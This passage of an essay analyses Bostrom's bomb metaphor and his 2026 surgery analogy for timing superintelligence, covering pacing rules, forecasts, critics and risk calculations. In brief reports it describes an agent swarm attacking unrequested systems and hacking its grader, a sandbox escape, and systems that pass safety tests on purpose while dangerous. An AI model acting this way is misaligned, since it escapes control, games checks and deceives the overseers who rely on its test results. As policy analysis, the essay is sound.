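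Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but pointed out that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his example of two older OpenAI models: GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability scale (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

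Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that developers could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be worse at predicting ordinary text but not much less dangerous. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing. The arithmetic above supports that view, because a flawed rule can lower p for everyone who follows it.

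### How many triggers are there?

If a trigger is the ability to build the most advanced AI, only a handful of companies hold one today, so the table's row for four developers is closer to the present than its row for a hundred. The small number is an advantage because four companies can meet in one room and a government can inspect all of them.

It may not last. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number as its threshold, so a rule based on computing power alone could miss some of the most capable models. Besides the final training run, a developer has to pay for skilled staff and many experiments, but those costs also fall once other people have published the methods.

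Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. A system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $12 million in four years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Restraint by the leading companies would no longer be enough, and something like Yudkowsky and Soares's controls on chips would be needed, unless the first superintelligence was safe and could help to stop the others. The number of triggers therefore matters most before anyone builds such a superintelligence, and a long delay would let that number grow.

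### How loud is the ticking?

In 2014 Bostrom wrote that the explosion might be many decades away and that superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century. By 2025 he was saying in interviews that nobody could be confident it wouldn't come within a year or two. He meant that people couldn't rule out such an early arrival, which is a weaker claim than predicting it.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Amodei thinks progress has sped up drastically again since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors.

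Forecasters still disagree. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

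Patel's forecast changed largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, which may be a poor guide to fields without anything like a computer-checked proof. But even Erdil's median is only fourteen years away, and a one-in-five chance within about two years is more than the faint tick in Bostrom's image. The view that it will take many decades is now a minority position that needs an argument.

### Three doubts about the bomb

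Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was partly a claim about timing. In the interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, Ng saw no realistic path from existing software to evil AI. One of his reasons was that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and were still far worse than human translators, so human-level AI would need very different algorithms. AI now translates well, and the path is easier to see. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

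Ng's other point, that work on the problem wasn't yet productive, has held up better. Amodei says something similar about the 2023 calls for a pause, arguing that models were then so simple that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. An early review, Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, made a related objection, comparing Bostrom's advice to preventing a storm in a thousand years by stopping a butterfly from flapping its wings today. Both objections weaken as superintelligence gets closer. Neither was ever a good reason to avoid building expertise and trustworthy institutions, which take years to develop and would have been useful under almost any forecast.

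Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, doubted that there would be an explosion at all. Cegłowski (2016), in *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, lists six premises behind it:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary physical object that a machine could in principle imitate.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, some of them far more intelligent.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
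5. A machine mind would work and redesign itself at electronic speed.
6. It would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals were.

The first four are fairly easy to accept. Cegłowski's doubts are mainly about what follows from them. He argues that intelligence is a vague notion and doesn't guarantee power. Einstein, for example, would have struggled to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Human minds also need years of contact with the world and with other people before they can do much.

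The sixth premise has turned out to be stronger than necessary, because companies now use AI systems to speed up AI research whether or not the systems want to improve. The fifth premise remains open, because training runs and experiments take time no matter how fast the machine thinks. If those delays are long, progress will be quick, but people will have some chance to react, which they would not have with an exploding bomb.

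Cegłowski begins with the physicists who, before the first nuclear test in 1945, checked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so Bostrom's children seem worse prepared than the physicists were.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether AI's effects would be as sudden as a bomb's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect rapid progress, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it changes the world. A hospital or a court needs time to adopt even an excellent system. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and want more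 effort put into making society resilient.

This argument is convincing about uses of AI that need somebody's permission, but less so about harm, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to reorganise. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. Resilience would help only if it were in place beforehand, which is another deadline. The central disagreement is whether AI can do enormous damage before institutions have chosen to rely on it.

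### The bomb and the exam

The bomb image also leaves out the benefits that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could bring. The best a bomb can do is not explode, and if superintelligence were like that, nothing would be lost by delaying it and a permanent ban would be the obvious policy. But the exam in the same passage could either realise people's dreams or destroy them, and the book's last sentence looks forward to a "compassionate and jubilant" future. Bostrom's later comparison with risky surgery also includes a benefit.

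Including AI's potential benefit makes the decision harder. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and if AI would bring cures sooner, any slowdown will lead to more such deaths. The person-affecting case for haste rests mainly on these deaths.

The exam comparison is also flawed, because candidates normally sit an exam on a fixed date and receive separate marks. The people building superintelligence can agree to delay it, and everyone may have to live with the result of whoever finishes first.

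## How have the image and the advice been used since 2014?

The bomb image became a headline in June 2016, when the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, published Tim Adams's interview with Bostrom as "Artificial intelligence: 'We're like children playing with a bomb'". Calum Chace's review of the book and a New Yorker profile of Bostrom in November 2015 had already used the image. The headline conveys the danger and the immaturity but omits the separate triggers, the absence of an adult and the determination Bostrom recommended in place of fear. Someone who saw only the headline might think the children could simply put the bomb down.

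The deadline idea also reached general readers, though without its slogan. Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a long essay on the blog Wait But Why, opens with Bostrom's line about "an extremely difficult problem with an unknown time to solve it". The line gives the reason for hurrying but leaves out the advice about which other questions to put off.

### Who took up the advice

Bostrom had run the Future of Humanity Institute since 2005, so he was well placed to follow his own advice. In 2015 the institute and colleagues at Cambridge set up the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, with Bostrom as director, to work on long-term AI policy. The centre is a clear example of the strategic analysis he recommended, but the chapter partly describes existing work, because the institute was studying these questions before the book came out.

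The book's effect on donors is easier to document. The centre's $1.5 million came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit distributing a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, about five months before announcing the gift. The book evidently impressed him, though this doesn't show whether chapter 15 did.

Sam Altman recommended the book too, in early 2015, and that December he and Musk helped to found OpenAI. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, counts both men among Bostrom's admirers. OpenAI's founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone, but the company also did a lot to speed up AI development, the kind of side effect the chapter warns about. They might have founded it without the book, but if *Superintelligence* deserves credit for the research centre, it may also deserve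 some of the blame for the AI race.

Research on AI governance can be traced directly to Bostrom's institute. Allan Dafoe led a programme there that became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. Bostrom's influence on Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, is less clear. It offered the institute up to about £13 million in 2018 and looks much like the donors Bostrom had hoped for, but its founders were already investigating global catastrophic risks before the book appeared. Similarly, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* addresses a question close to Bostrom's, but people worried about the same deadline could easily arrive at it independently.

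Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Al-Sibai recalls that Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy". The chapter's advice on capacity-building is mostly about finding good people and good donors. The institute had found both, but it had trouble with its host, a problem not covered in the chapter. Some of the capacity, such as Dafoe's programme, survived because it had already moved elsewhere.

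### From a bomb to an operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient may live several more months. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it will add many years of better health.

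A roulette player is safe until the game starts, but the patient is already dying. Bostrom argues that everyone is in the patient's position, since about 170,000 people die every day. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

The paper takes the person-affecting perspective throughout. Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

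Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 1,400-year figure soon drew news coverage of its own. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put it in the headline, but in the line below called the estimate hypothetical and noted that no clinical evidence supported it. In the paper, the figure is an assumption used in the calculation.

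The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If a successful launch raised people's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's medium value, it works out at about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far off to count for much. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 72%.

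Another reason for caution in Bostrom's later models is that an extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately.

### When is it worth waiting?

A patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. In the same way, a delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom models this by supposing that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch and that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 50%, his formula gives these results:

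| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when safety work helps at a moderate rate. When it hardly helps, waiting loses lives and gains little, and when it helps very quickly, a short wait is enough.

In the 5% row, once the risk is down to 32%, another year of safety work would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had a 68% chance of surviving the launch, so those deaths would lower the average chance of survival by about 1.7 points. The value of the year of ordinary life that people get while they wait makes up the small difference.

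Safety progress probably won't be steady, however. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

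On this view, pausing for a month just after the system is built improves safety much more than pausing for a month today. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then wait, usually for a few months or a few years, before deploying it fully. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The plan depends on people being able to contain a dangerous system while they study it, which is a lot to assume after OpenAI's sandbox escape in August 2026. It also depends on what they can learn from the system. In one version of the model, researchers run safety tests, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. But a dangerous system may behave well on purpose, as Bostrom warned in 2014. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing tests, good results could persuade people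 to launch when they should wait.

### Who would pause?

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The pause might come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could leap ahead when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, and then nobody would get AI's benefits.

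He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle.

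According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of Bostrom's July 2026 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he thought a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, but doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible under so much competition. This leaves a serious gap in the plan, because the pause matters most when the leader has the most to lose by stopping, and Bostrom distrusts both the companies' willingness to stop and many of the ways governments might make them.

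### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised readers who knew him for his work on existential risk, but its main idea is old. In the abstract of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he already said he would consider whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. The endnote in *Superintelligence* about accepting a 21% risk instead of 20% is a small version of the 2026 calculation.

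His practical message has changed more. In 2014 he was wary of speeding up machine intelligence and saw advantages in a ten-year delay. In 2026 he suggests moving quickly towards the capability and pausing briefly at the end. Most of this difference comes from the change of perspective. Bostrom notes in the paper that, from the impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

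Bostrom told critics online that he was not endorsing the person-affecting perspective as correct. He thought it might be part of a more complex view, or one voice in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories have influence. He had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective as well, but left it out because the paper was already long, and said he might never get round to it.

Bostrom hasn't withdrawn anything he argued in 2014, but he has published only the half of the analysis that favours speed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his own thinking about AI, objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the rest. This is a fair complaint about a paper whose subject is urgency.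 The paper states its perspective plainly, but people can easily repeat "surgery, not roulette" without mentioning that perspective.

### Who is the patient?

Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk on their behalf. He doubts they would. He expects most ordinary people would think it mad even to be asked whether they would accept a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life.

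When another critic said that the analysis ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want to know the odds. He added that the real decision would probably come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it was useful to work out which way to nudge it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

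Consent is also harder here than in a hospital because everybody has to have the same operation at the same time. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. By Bostrom's formula, an immediate launch is best for someone who expects to live another 10 years, while a delay of about 15 years is best for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. Many old people would rather wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out.

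### How much do the assumptions decide?

Several critics thought the premises more or less guaranteed the conclusion. If superintelligence is the only way to escape death, and only the people now alive count, almost any gamble on it will look good. One critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had, we might not be here.

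Others asked about different ways to live longer, such as anti-ageing medicine or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make a longer delay worthwhile. The paper includes scenarios in which the death rate falls sharply before the launch, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Critics also complained that the basic choice in the paper is between long life and death, although a badly aligned superintelligence, or a few people controlling an obedient one, might keep everyone else alive in terrible conditions.

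The perspective had defenders too. One argued that people's behaviour shows they care far more about themselves and their living relatives than about distant generations, and cited a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Bostrom made a similar point about governments, which spend much more on present citizens than on future ones. But caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all, and even a little concern changes the answer considerably. Here are the results of waiting for various periods if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year:

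| Delay | Risk at launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 years |
| 9 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 22 years | 16% | 694 years |
| 40 years | 6% | 507 years |

A purely person-affecting planner would choose a delay of 9 years. One reader of the paper proposed testing whether people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If they would, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk of extinction. The sacrifice is modest, since they could still expect to live nearly 700 years. Even if existing people matter most, a short delay is therefore justified only if future people count for almost nothing, or if safety work is much faster or much less effective than in this example.

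### Killing 97% to save 3%

One objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. A critic applied this to the 97% limit. If a superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 3% of 1,400, or 42 years, slightly better than 40. The simple model therefore favours a deal that nearly everyone would find monstrous.

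The critic added that Bostrom's original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations. If 3% of humanity survived, about 240 million people could rebuild, but the gamble has a 97% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom answered that the model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. People who dislike unequal outcomes might also object to a deal in which a few live for centuries and the rest die at once. The critic replied that the more elaborate models have the same problem with smaller numbers. In the example above, the best plan for existing people still carries a 32% risk, which in the model is equivalent to killing about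 a third of humanity.

Bostrom's first answer is correct, but it means that life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide whether to launch. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress may excuse a bystander who doesn't try to stop the technology, but it does much less to excuse a developer who knows the odds and decides to launch.
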